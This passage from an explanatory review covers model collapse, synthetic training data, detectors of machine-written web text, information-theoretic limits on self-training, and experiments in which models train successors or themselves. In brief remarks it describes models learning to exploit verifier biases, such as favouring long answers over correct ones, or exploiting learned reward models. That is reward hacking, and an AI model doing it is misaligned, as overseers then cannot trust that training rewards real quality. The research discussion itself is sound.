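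In Turgeman and Tirer's analysis, learning slows once more than half of new text is synthetic. Measured shares are still below that level, but at the current pace they could pass it within a few years.

### Separating human from machine text

A developer might respond by discarding every page that a detector flags. Of 1,000 English-only pages, about 328 contain machine text. At Visokay's error rates, the open detector would catch 236 of these and miss 92. It would also flag 30 of the 672 human-written pages. About one-eighth of the 734 pages left would still contain machine text.

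The filter would do more harm to pages that mix English with another language. The open detector flagged 28.5% of such pages from before 2022, when people wrote almost all of them. If it still flags human pages at that rate, then out of 1,000 bilingual pages the filter would remove about 145 that contain machine text and 227 that don't. The developer would be discarding unusual human writing to protect the tail of the distribution.

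The open tools are also falling behind the models. He and Govindan built their method on Binoculars, which detects text that is unusually predictable to a language model. They scored 15 pages from each site and combined the results, which cut false alarms to 0.12% of human-written sites. In mid-2025, the method recognised nearly all the sites they made with the commercial website builder Wix. Wix then overhauled its builder, and in September 2026 the method caught none of 67 new sites. It also missed every site they generated with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 or Kimi K3, so they treat their 20.9% as a minimum. Visokay's group used Binoculars as a second detector and tested their tools partly on text from 2023-era models, so their estimate may also be low.

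Commercial detectors are more accurate. Pangram's detector correctly classified all 1,320 pages in a test by He and Govindan that mixed new Wix posts with pages from 2014. In Visokay's tests, a Pangram model flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022 as machine-written, and caught 71% of non-English machine text, compared with 36% for the open detector. But He and Govindan paid about $100 to check their 1,320 pages. At that price, checking the 1.6 billion usable pages in an average Common Crawl snapshot would cost about $120 million, although a large developer could presumably negotiate a discount or train its own detector.

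*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) scores whole collections of text instead. The score combines the range of vocabulary, the frequency of rare phrases and how much three small language models differ in the probability they assign to the text. It ranked collections by how much machine-generated text they contained, even when that text came from model families the team had held out. A simple threshold produced four times the intended rate of false alarms until the team recalibrated it on separate clean text. In a small fine-tuning test, contamination didn't lower accuracy, and removing more than the contaminated share risked doing harm, so it is uncertain whether aggressive filtering is worthwhile.

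Records of where a text came from would avoid the guesswork, but few exist. Dolezal and colleagues consider text watermarks, hidden patterns that a model adds to its output, too easy to circumvent. They suggest certifying human work instead, with cryptographic records like those of C2PA, a standard for tracing the origin of media files. Such records can't help with the billions of pages that already exist. The most useful record is the date on which an archive saved a page, since almost everything from before 2022 was written by people. Schaeffer and colleagues note that leading laboratories already have such text. It doesn't cover later events, though, so developers still need recent pages.

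### Signs of narrowing

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that researchers should worry less about total collapse and more about the loss of diversity already under way. Dolezal and colleagues looked for this loss on the web by encoding the meanings of texts as vectors, as in Gu's experiment, and comparing them. Texts they classed as AI-generated or AI-assisted were on average 33% more similar to one another than the other texts were, with scores of 0.070 and 0.053. Both scores are low on a scale where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Texts were also more similar overall in months with more AI text.

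Some of this similarity may come from who uses AI to write. He and Govindan found a clear financial motive behind about 80% of the mostly machine-written sites, compared with 60% of the others. Plumbers' websites resemble one another no matter who writes them, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the models from that of the subject matter.

The evidence on style is mixed. In Pew's sample of pages published after ChatGPT's release, em dashes roughly doubled between 2023 and 2026, Oxford commas rose 63%, and words such as "delve" and "tapestry" more than doubled. Dolezal and colleagues found no statistically significant loss of variety in writing style, although 83% of the Americans they surveyed believed it was happening. They also found no significant link between AI text and false statements, which gives some support to Schaeffer's view that synthetic text online is not simply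 getting worse.

The next generation of models, if trained on these pages, learns from a narrower range of content than the number of pages suggests. This uniformity is not model collapse in itself, since a single generation of models can produce it.

### What developers generate on purpose

Developers who release their models' weights have described substantial use of synthetic data in pre-training. The largest figure is in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026), which covers a 400-billion-parameter model from the American company Arcee AI. The developers generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for a mixture of 20 trillion, and trained the model on 17 trillion. If they sampled the mixture evenly, about 40% of the training data was synthetic.

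Other reports give less detail. According to *Motif 3* (2026), from the Korean company Motif Technologies, the model trained on about 12.5 trillion tokens. Web pages were the largest component, and the rest included synthetic question-and-answer pairs. About 70% of the corpus came from Nvidia's public Nemotron collections. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), from SK Telecom, describes 8.2 trillion tokens, including new synthetic data from the company's own models and outside open models. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), from the software company JetBrains, gives a figure of 10.6 trillion tokens and reports that synthetic code complements human code, particularly in smaller models.

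These totals are also relevant to one of Schaeffer's five trends, the growth of training sets. Meta's training sets grew to 15 trillion tokens by 2024, but these four models, all from 2026, used between 8 and 17 trillion. Their developers are smaller than Meta, so the largest laboratories may have used more. If training sets have stopped growing while the supply of text continues to grow, what developers do is closer to "accumulate and subsample" than to "accumulate".

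Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), most of them from the company Hugging Face, ran controlled comparisons to test what synthetic data contributes in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* They generated over a trillion tokens by having models rewrite web pages. They then trained models with 1.2 billion parameters from scratch on 21 billion tokens, half rewritten and half original, and averaged the scores on twelve benchmarks.

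| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Web pages selected for educational quality | 11.8 |
| DCLM, the best collection of human web text | 13.8 |
| Half web pages, half Wikipedia-style paraphrases | 13.1 |
| Half web pages, half step-by-step tutorials | 14.3 |
| Half web pages, half maths problems with solutions | 15.3 |

Plain paraphrasing didn't beat the best human collection, but turning pages into exercises did. Mixtures with 10% to 90% synthetic text brought gains, and 60% to 80% worked best. Some original web text remained essential. These results agree with what Kang's group found for rewritten text.

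The size of the rewriting model mattered little beyond a certain point. A 6.2-billion-parameter model scored 14.4 when trained with rewrites from a 270-million-parameter model, 16.9 with rewrites from a 1-billion-parameter model and 16.7 with rewrites from a 27-billion-parameter model. One possible reason is that the rewriter gets the facts from the web page and only has to change their form. This reasoning would not apply to a model that had to supply the facts itself.

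Benchmarks can favour one kind of data over another. SYNTH, the fully synthetic corpus from PleIAs, scored 10.0 on the test used by Niklaus and colleagues, below every human collection except low-quality web pages. According to *It's All Training*, a 600-million-parameter model trained on SYNTH could answer questions without further training, while the same model trained on web data gave no valid answers. After further training, the web model remained more than ten points behind. Niklaus and colleagues tested knowledge, reading and reasoning by giving the model three worked examples before each question, whereas PleIAs designed its corpus to teach question answering directly. Neither test measures how much rare content a model has lost.

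All these comparisons cover a single round of generation. Outsiders can't tell how many rounds produced the text in a commercial corpus, because a model that rewrites web pages may have been trained on synthetic text. The four reports also give no figure for how much of the web text classed as human is machine-written. Motif's data run to March 2026, when the machine-written share was about a fifth by Visokay's estimates. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish much less about the make-up of their training data.

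It is also impossible to know how a finished model would have turned out with different data. In 2024, Yunzhen Feng told Transformer that synthetic data would probably still produce better models, but with smaller gains than human data, and that nobody had tried it at the scale of the largest training runs. That last claim is no longer quite true, since Arcee's 8 trillion synthetic tokens are more than half of what Meta used for Llama 3. His prediction about gains remains open, because testing it would require training a second model of the same size on human text alone.

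### Many models learning from one another

Motif and SK Telecom both used Nvidia's Nemotron-CC collection. For an earlier version of it, researchers had models rephrase two trillion tokens. Models from different companies can therefore learn from the same generated text. Most collapse experiments don't capture this because they follow a single line of models.

Hodel and West compared groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 small models. They split a fixed amount of Wikipedia text evenly among the models in a group, then pooled the models' output, shuffled it and divided it among them for the next round. They ran this for ten rounds, discarding the previous round's data each round. A single model did best for the first two or three rounds, but its perplexity then rose quickly. The group of four had the lowest average perplexity over all ten rounds. The group of sixteen started badly and improved, and in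 a run of twenty rounds the best group size was larger.

Hodel and West conclude that models can correct one another's errors, and that a few dominant models would speed up collapse. The benefit persisted when they added 10% real text or changed the sampling temperature, and it was greater with larger models. However, part of the benefit may come from each model training less. In a group of sixteen, each model saw only a sixteenth of the text per round, so it made fewer updates and stayed closer to the original pre-trained model. The models also began as identical copies, so they differed less than models from separate companies would.

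Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, worked out which networks of models avoid collapse. They define collapse as a much higher error than that of a model trained on the same amount of real data. In their theory, each model learns in every round from fresh output of the models or data sources connected to it. A source is stable if it never changes, like a fixed supply of real data or a model that nobody retrains.

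Suppose model A learns only from its own output, and model B learns from both A and real data. Both collapse, because A's errors keep growing and B keeps learning from them. Now suppose model C learns from real data, and model D learns only from C. Neither collapses, even though D never trains on real data. In general, a model collapses exactly when it learns, directly or through others, from a model that has no stable source behind it. Wu and colleagues proved this for linear regression and, with large samples, for a broad class of standard statistical methods.

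By this rule, the present web looks fairly safe, because practically every language model learns from some human text. A published collection such as Nemotron-CC also counts as stable, since its contents don't change from one round to the next. But the rule is for judging whether errors will grow out of control, and is little help in judging how similar models are. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* found that when every model learns from all the others, their performance can improve while they become more alike. Companies that train on the same synthetic data may see both effects, and their models may also have the same gaps.

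## Whether collapse implies a ceiling on models training stronger models

Keeping the error bounded is enough for a developer who wants the next model to be no worse than the last, but weak-to-strong bootstrapping requires each model to be better than the one that trained it. Some researchers argue that the mathematics behind collapse makes this impossible, because a model that gets all its information about the world from its predecessor can't have more of it than the predecessor had. The first model would then set a ceiling for all the others.

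### The argument from information

The argument relies on the data processing inequality, a basic result in information theory. Mutual information, written I(X;Y), is the amount by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X on average. Its unit is the bit, which is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose Y depends on X, and Z depends on Y but has no other connection to X. Then

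I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Nothing that anyone does to Y can produce a Z that contains more information about X than Y did.

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof. Y and Z together contain the same information about X whichever of them comes first, so

I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

where I(X;Z|Y) is what Z adds for someone who already knows Y. Here that is zero, because Z's only connection with X runs through Y. The last term can't be negative, so I(X;Z) can't exceed I(X;Y).

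For example, suppose a church has either a tower or a spire, with equal probability. A first model learns which it is from a source that is right 90% of the time, so it has 0.53 bits of information out of a possible one. A second model learns only from the first and miscopies the answer 10% of the time, so it is right 82% of the time and has 0.32 bits. A third model, learning only from the second with the same error rate, is right 76% of the time and has 0.20 bits. Perfect copying would preserve the 0.53 bits, but no later model in the chain could have more.

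Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, applies this reasoning to language models, with the real distribution in place of the church and each model as a copyist. Zenil concludes that self-training can only preserve or lose information about the real distribution. In two further theorems, as in the bell-curve loop, the output loses variety, and its average drifts once the share of new real data shrinks towards zero. Zenil infers that real data are a "permanent necessity", and that a system improving itself mainly on its own output will degenerate rather than set off the runaway growth in ability that some forecasters expect.

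*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats collapse as a separate obstacle to self-improvement that would hold back even a system with a perfect model of itself.

### What the inequality leaves out

The inequality gives the direction of change but not its rate. If each model in the church example miscopied one answer in a million instead of one in ten, a hundred generations would lower reliability from the first model's 90% to about 89.99%. Zenil's theorem about the drifting average also assumes that developers discard old data in each generation. Turgeman and Tirer showed that when data accumulate, a model can converge on the real distribution even if the share of real data falls slowly to zero.

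Developers also rarely build the chain that the argument describes; a stronger model usually trains on the original real data as well as on its predecessor's output. The information in the real data then sets the limit, and the predecessor may have learned only part of it. If an archive mentions the church's spire once and the first model didn't learn it, the second still can.

Models from different developers or years have also been trained on different data. The essay *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* notes that OpenAI says it has deleted GPT-3's training datasets, so GPT-3's output may contain traces of books that later models were never trained on. People also give chatbots private documents to work from, and some of that material reaches the web only in the chatbots' answers.

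The biggest gap in the argument is that it doesn't distinguish skill from information. Mutual information counts everything that follows from known facts as already known, which is true only for a reader with unlimited computing power. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so by this measure a grandmaster knows no more about chess than a beginner with the rulebook. *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* suggests training a language model on games by Stockfish, a chess program that plays better than any human. The games add no information to the rules, but they give the model the results of computation it couldn't do itself. Programs that learn a game by playing against themselves benefit in the same way.

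Mathematics offers a more striking case. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof takes up 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs. The hypothesis follows from axioms that mathematicians had long accepted, so its proof contains no new information in the sense of the inequality, even though nobody had known whether the hypothesis was true.

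*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes epiplexity, a measure of how much structure a learner with limited computation can extract from data, excluding whatever remains unpredictable to that learner. Unlike mutual information, epiplexity can grow through computation alone.

They tested this on rows of 64 cells, each on or off, that change step by step under a fixed rule. They filled rows at random, ran a rule for 48 steps, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. One rule produced a periodic pattern, which the models learned quickly. Another produced rows that looked random, in which the models found no structure to learn. A third produced complicated but partly predictable patterns, and the models improved slowly but learned a great deal. All three datasets took the same amount of computation to produce, so a developer who generates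 data this way still has to choose the right computation.

Zenil's proposed remedy supports this objection. The paper recommends that AI systems search for short programs that could have generated their data, and its first version describes such methods as escaping the inequality. But the inequality covers all processing, including search. If searching for programs can make a system more capable without new information, other kinds of computation might too. In a revised version, Zenil accepts that the search creates no information and says that it finds explanations a smaller search would have missed.

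### What a model can learn from its own judgement

Self-training can also make a model reliable at something it does only occasionally. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this sharpening. They agree that training on its own output can't give a model information it lacks, but argue that the model may contain knowledge it seldom uses. In their simplest method, the model writes several responses to each question and scores them itself, and the developer fine-tunes it on the highest-scoring ones. The score can be the probability the model assigns to the whole response.

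A model can train a stronger one because judging a response is often easier than finding a good one. A model can quickly calculate the probability of a given response, but no known method efficiently finds the most probable response in every case.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time. The right answer is already its most likely output, yet 70% of its attempts are wrong. If it tries ten times, there is a 97% chance that the right answer appears at least once, and the scoring will then pick it. A successor that learned these picks perfectly would be right 97% of the time, with no more information about the question than the first model had.

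Sharpening does harm when the model's most common answer is wrong. Suppose the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one wrong answer 40% of the time. The wrong answer would be selected more than 99% of the time, and the successor would almost never be right on that question. Over many questions, sharpening can raise accuracy only to about the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right.

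Huang and colleagues tested seven models on six tasks, choosing the most probable of 50 responses. This was often more accurate than the usual method of taking the most probable word at each step. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses also improved accuracy in the cases they tried. But a high probability doesn't guarantee that a response is correct, and in the trivia test by Sumit and colleagues, training on the most confident answers made the model overconfident.

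Sharpening by filtering also requires coverage, meaning that the original model must already give good responses a reasonable probability. Finding a response with a probability of one in a million takes about a million attempts. Huang and colleagues showed that a version based on reinforcement learning can avoid this requirement by deliberately exploring unlikely responses.

### What an outside check adds

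Li and colleagues extended the inequality to loops that receive a signal S from outside the model, such as the results of a program's tests. If Z_t is the model in round t, then

I(X;Z_{t+1}) ≤ I(X;Z_t) + I(X;S|Z_t)

The last term is the information in the signal that the model didn't already have. Without a signal, the term is zero and the original ceiling applies.

The last term depends on how many outcomes the check has. A pass-or-fail result has two, so it carries at most one bit, and only when both results are equally likely does it carry a full bit. Choosing one of k candidates carries at most log₂ k bits, so someone who picks the best of 1,024 samples adds at most 10 bits, however long the samples are. Producing more samples adds no information by itself, but gives the check more to choose from.

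Mistakes by the verifier reduce the amount further. If 30% of a model's answers are right, as in the earlier odds example, each verdict carries the following information about whether an answer is right:

| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Information per verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.88 bits |
| 90% | 10% | 0.46 bits |
| 60% | 30% | 0.06 bits |
| 55% | 50% | 0.002 bits |

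A million verdicts from the second verifier would carry about 460,000 bits, roughly the size of a 10,000-word plain-text file and tiny next to a pre-training corpus of trillions of tokens. But the model has already written the answers, so the verdicts only have to mark which ones are good. Li and colleagues argue that this makes verdicts an efficient way to teach. Training on a single reference answer ties the lesson to one particular wording, while a pass-or-fail check treats every correct answer alike, so what the model learns from it carries over more easily to other tasks.

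In the two-label simulations by Feng and colleagues, models trained on synthetic examples that had passed a perfect verifier did as well as models trained on the same number of clean examples.

Taken literally, the formula undercounts some of the most useful checks. A proof checker's verdict follows from fixed rules, so a reader who knew the rules and had unlimited computing power would learn nothing from it. Li and colleagues still count proof checkers as outside signals, which is reasonable because real models often can't work out the verdict themselves. Either way, each verdict provides at most one bit of information.

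### Three kinds of loop

The ceiling argument is correct for an *imitation-only* loop, in which each model trains only on its predecessor's unselected output. Nothing in the loop favours better answers over worse ones, so training does not push a model to use its unused knowledge, even if it has a great deal.

In a *self-judged* loop, the model or a copy of it selects the output. The limit on information is the same, but the model's skill can rise until it reliably gives the answers it judges best.

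A model used as a judge can itself go wrong if developers keep retraining it. Li and colleagues trained a model to judge whether responses met a user's requirements, which it had to infer from the conversation. They then repeatedly retrained it on its own verdicts about the same responses. It accepted fewer responses after each round and eventually rejected nearly all of them, although its criticisms looked plausible at every stage.

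A fixed judge prevents this drift but leaves a ceiling. Every later model derives from the first model and the judge, so by the inequality none can have more information than those two had together at the start. A separate judge with knowledge the model lacks raises the ceiling once. Further rounds can bring the model closer to the ceiling but can't raise it again.

In an *externally checked* loop, each round adds new results from outside the models, such as a program's test results, a proof checker's verdicts or a laboratory measurement. The available information can keep growing, so the inequality sets no fixed ceiling. The limits come instead from what the checks can test, how often they are wrong and how many the developer can afford.

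### Limits that more rounds don't remove

A check can't select an answer that the model never produces, but checking an answer in parts can make it practical to find very rare answers. Suppose a proof has ten steps and the model has a one-in-a-hundred chance of getting each step right. The chance of writing the whole proof correctly in one attempt is one in 10²⁰. If a checker can approve each step before the model attempts the next, the model needs about a hundred attempts per step, or a thousand in total. This works only if someone can divide the problem into steps that the model has some chance of completing.

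Zenil argues that self-improvement through a verifier requires a perfect one, which doesn't exist for open-ended work in language or science. The table above shows that this is too strict, because a verifier that is often wrong still supplies information if it is right more often than chance. Systematic errors are harder to deal with, because mistakes that the verifier makes every time build up over the rounds. Li and colleagues add that models tend to learn the simplest pattern that accounts for the verdicts. If the verifier favours long answers, for example, a model may learn to write long answers before it learns to write correct ones.

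A verifier from the same family as the generator may be especially likely to share its faults. Zenil's revised paper compares how 26 language models from five families predicted the next digit in simple sequences. The models' predictions departed from any mixture of the simple rules behind the sequences, and these departures were more alike within a family (a correlation of 0.47) than between families (0.29). Zenil calls the finding exploratory, partly because the test was chosen after an earlier one found no family effect.

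Some facts cannot be deduced from the information a model already has, such as whether a particular church has a tower or a spire, or how a new drug affects patients. Learning them requires observation, but a system that chooses its observations well may need only a few.

Zenil tested this with 48 hidden rules, each generating a string of ones and zeros. A program saw the first eight digits and had fourteen rounds to work out the rule. When it added its own predictions to the evidence in each round, by the end its guesses about 64 later digits were 54% accurate, although they agreed perfectly with the evidence it had accepted. When an outside source revealed the true digit at a random position in each round, accuracy reached 99%. When the program asked for the digit it was least certain about, it identified all 48 rules, in about five rounds on average.

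Those five rounds are close to the fewest possible. Zenil took the rules from a set of 11,250, and eight digits would leave about 44 candidates if they divided the set evenly. Finding the right one among them takes five or six yes-or-no answers. This case was easy because the program could search a list that was certain to contain the right rule, which a scientist usually doesn't have.

### The case for continued improvement

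Schaul (2024), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues against a ceiling in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*. Schaul argues that a system with no outside input can master any ability if its feedback is informative and matches what its designers want, its experience is broad enough, and it has enough computing power and memory. The system could then improve far beyond what its initial data contained.

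Schaul's example is a system that writes mathematical statements and proofs, with a proof checker to verify them. It earns a reward for each new proof of a statement in a given collection, builds up smaller results that it can reuse, and eventually proves the Riemann hypothesis. The actual proof two years later shows that this goal was within reach of AI-assisted computation, but not that such a closed loop works, because a mathematician took part and Claude had learned from a large body of human writing.

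The disagreement over closed loops is partly about what counts as inside the loop. Schaul includes the whole system, proof checker and all, and calls it closed, while Li and colleagues include only the model and would call the same system open. Neither side expects a model to keep improving by imitating itself.

Schaul also accepts that mathematics avoids the difficulty of getting reliable feedback, the hardest condition to meet. Schaul thinks no current way of training language models provides good enough feedback for a closed system. Predicting the next token is a poor guide to what users want, human ratings require people, and a model trained to imitate those ratings has weaknesses that the system can exploit. Schaul proposes having models play many narrow language games, such as debates and negotiations, each with its own scoring rule. A separate critic would decide which games are worth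 playing after seeing what the models learn from them.

This lowers the demands on any one scoring rule, but the critic still needs a way to distinguish real progress from apparent progress. Models also have to keep finding problems that teach them something. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) describes a model that set and solved its own problems, but stopped making sustained progress when guided only by rewards.

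The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) combines Schaul's conditions with Zenil's theorems. It concludes that, in theory, a system can refine itself to a limited extent without new outside resources, but open-ended improvement needs either a continuing supply of them or some ingredient that current systems lack. The survey counts computing power as an outside resource, along with data and contact with an environment, so a developer who keeps adding computing power isn't running a closed loop in the survey's sense.

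In the revised paper, Zenil moves much closer to this position. He says that a model isn't in a closed loop if it tests faster code against a trusted benchmark, submits proofs to a sound checker or learns from experiments, and that a highly autonomous system could keep seeking outside evidence. Better models might design more informative experiments, which would speed up later improvement. Zenil still doubts that today's models have a general enough way of proposing explanations and testing them independently. He says it would count against his thesis if a system that only learns to match its data made sustained discoveries across changing fields, confirmed from outside.

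## What repeated self-training has achieved in experiments

A self-training loop that could improve a model in principle may still fail in practice, because the result also depends on how the model learns. Most experiments on this use models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than commercial ones, and few run for more than five rounds.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI asked whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They used a small model in place of the human supervisor. They fine-tuned it on correct answers to a task, had it label new examples, and then fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. To see how well the large model could do with correct answers, they also fine-tuned a copy of it on them. All the models were from the GPT-4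 family, and the computing power used in their original training differed by up to seven orders of magnitude.

Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

(student − weak teacher) / (student taught with correct answers − weak teacher)

If the weak teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and a copy of the student trained on correct answers 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the copy. It would have recovered none of the gap if it had only matched the teacher's 60%.

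Student models trained on labels from smaller teacher models almost always outperformed those teachers. On 22 standard language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap between their teacher's performance and what they would have achieved if trained on correct labels. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% of that gap when teacher and student were close in size, but almost none of it when the teachers were the smallest models.

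The chess results led the team to try several small steps instead of one large one. The smallest model taught a slightly larger one, which taught a larger one still, which taught the largest. On chess, this bootstrapping clearly improved the final student, and accuracy kept rising with student size instead of levelling off. It helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling, which means predicting which of several chatbot answers people prefer. Students on that task typically recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Reward modelling was the task closest to the team's real concern, since developers use such predictions to train chatbots.

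The gains depended on the students imitating their teachers imperfectly. With unlimited labels, a student that fitted them exactly would copy its teacher's mistakes and recover nothing. When the gap between teacher and student was large, accuracy often rose and then fell during the student's first pass through the labels. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment required the correct answers. Adding a training term that reinforced the student's own confident predictions worked better. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

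Later theory supports this account. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces the student's limits mainly to the quality of the weak model and to the training objective, and warns against training too long on weak labels. It also proves that, for regression and under certain assumptions, a student can beat its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree, so the guaranteed gain is zero for a student that copies its teacher perfectly.

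The weak-to-strong experiment is weaker evidence than its name suggests that bootstrapping can produce better models. The large models had already learned from a huge amount of human text, and the weak labels only drew out what they knew. Even a student that recovered the whole performance gap would be no better than one trained on correct answers. Burns and colleagues also warn that the text included examples of human-level performance, so abilities beyond that level might be harder to draw out.

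### Loops that run the code

Later work changed the weaker model's job. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a model invents programming problems instead of providing labels, and a Python interpreter determines the answers.

Each problem consists of a program, an input and the resulting output, one of which is hidden for the model to work out from the others. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits several examples. Python runs each proposed program twice to check that the result doesn't vary, and later checks the model's answer. The model gets a larger reward for proposing problems that it solves less often, but no reward for those that it always or never solves. The loop starts from a single example, a function that returns its input unchanged. The model both proposes and solves problems at every training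 step, so there are no separate rounds.

The team tested the results on standard programming and maths benchmarks that the loop never trained on. The "Average" in the table weights the two subjects equally.

| Starting model | Average before | Average after | Gain in programming | Gain in maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion | 35.0 | 40.7 | 3.7 | 7.7 |
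| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 | 3.6 | 22.8 |

The best comparable 7-billion-parameter model, trained by other researchers on 57,000 maths problems chosen by people, averaged 48.6. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models started with the same score, but the larger one gained 3 points more. On tests similar to the training problems, the smallest Qwen model levelled off, while the two larger ones were still improving after 200 steps.

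"Zero" in the title refers only to the problems and answers, because all the starting models had already learned from human text and code. Much of the gain probably came from sharpening skills the models already had, which would explain why larger models, with more unused ability, gained more. Python can check whether an answer is right but not whether the problem was worth solving. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* adds that the problem-setter in such a loop tends to drift towards trivial problems, such as programs that return their input unchanged.

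An exact check does not guarantee stable training either. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen2.5 models on competitive programming problems, with a grader that rewarded only correct solutions. In one 200-step run, the 7-billion-parameter model's first-attempt success rate rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps, then fell almost to zero, although the problems and grading never changed. Lin argues that early training strengthens useful habits the model already has, while further training narrows it to a few brittle patterns and overwrites its general ability to write code.

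Lin then ran ten consecutive campaigns of 20 steps each. On average, the 7-billion-parameter model ended the series at 11.8% and a 3-billion one at 4.9%. Penalties for moving too far from the earlier parameters didn't prevent the falls. Stopping each campaign soon after the expected peak and continuing from the best saved version raised the larger model's final score to 22.2%. A different training method, GRPO, which scores each answer relative to other answers to the same problem, reached 20.7%. But within a typical campaign the score still ended about 17 points below its peak. Both final scores were below the 25% at which the long run had started, though the two set-ups may not be directly comparable.

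A developer with a reliable test can recover from this kind of collapse by returning to the best saved version of the model, though the collapse still wastes computing power. A programming loop therefore needs good training methods as well as a reliable test.

### Loops that mark their own work

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) removed the outside check. It uses two copies of one model, a challenger that writes maths problems and a solver that answers each problem ten times. The solver's most common answer becomes the label, even if it is wrong. The challenger gets the highest reward for problems on which about half of the solver's answers agree, and only problems with three to seven matching answers enter the training set. The solver then learns to give the labelled answers, and the next round begins.

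The table shows average scores on seven maths benchmarks. The last two rows show how many of the solver's labels were right, judged against answers from Google's Gemini.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, 0.6 billion parameters | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| Score, 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| Score, 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |
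| Labels right, 0.6 billion | | 71% | 53% | 51% | 44% |
| Labels right, 4 billion | | 71% | 56% | 49% | 42% |

Most of the improvement came in the first round. The 4-billion-parameter model gained 5.5, 0.4 and 0.6 points over the first three rounds, then lost 2.6 in the fourth. The *R-Zero* project page shows a similar pattern for an 8-billion-parameter model, which gained 4.2, 0.5 and 0.9 points over three rounds.

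The labels got worse partly because the challenger succeeded in writing harder problems. In a separate check of the 4-billion-parameter model, with OpenAI's GPT-4o providing the correct answers, 79% of labels were right in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. Without voting, the solver that produced the labels got 48% of the problems right in the first round and 45% in the third, so voting added 31 points in the first round but only 18 in the third. The solver therefore had less to learn from the labels by the third round, although the figures are rough because the check used only 200 problems per round.

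Huang, Yu and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are the main cause of the later decline. The smallest model peaked when 71% of its labels were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving when only 49% were. They suspect that training only on the models' own output also reduces variety or amplifies the models' biases, as in model collapse.

They also had a single model write and solve the problems. Its score peaked after one round, and by the third round only 33% of its labels were right. Absolute Zero also uses one model for both tasks, but Python determines the correct answers, so the model's confident mistakes don't become labels.

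Human labels helped, but the gains did not always continue with more rounds. Training the original 4-billion-parameter model only on labelled human problems brought it to 49.0. Using R-Zero before the same human problems brought it to 51.3 after two rounds, but only 49.6 after three. The 8-billion-parameter model was still improving after three rounds, at 56.8 compared with 53.2 for human problems alone.

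In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) compared both methods on the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Absolute Zero, which has the exact check, scored 46.4 on the maths benchmarks, while R-Zero scored 49.1. But R-Zero practises maths and Absolute Zero practises programming, so the comparison partly measures how closely the training resembled the test. The scores also come from short runs, before R-Zero's labels have done the most damage. None of these studies adds an exact check to the same loop while keeping everything else unchanged, which would be the cleanest test of what the check contributes over many rounds.

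### Accuracy and variety

Li, He and colleagues ran R-Zero for five rounds. The 4-billion-parameter model's score rose to 49.1, then fell to 42.9, close to where it had started. They attributed the decline to repeated questions. R-Zero penalises similar questions, but only within one batch and only when the wording is similar. The challenger could therefore reuse old questions or write new ones that needed the same method, such as one problem about chickens and rabbits and another about cars and wheels. GPT-4o judged that 71% of new questions repeated earlier ones at the start of the run and 84% at the end, even though R-Zero's own repetition penalty fell during the run.

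Their version, R-Diverse, translates each question into a short program and penalises the challenger when that program resembles any from earlier rounds. It also draws about 30% of each training set from old questions, similar to the accumulate and subsample workflow. The share of repeated questions fell from 59% to 53%. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 50.7 after three rounds and 52.6 after five, while the 8-billion-parameter model scored 55.4 and 56.5. Both scores were still rising when the experiment ended.

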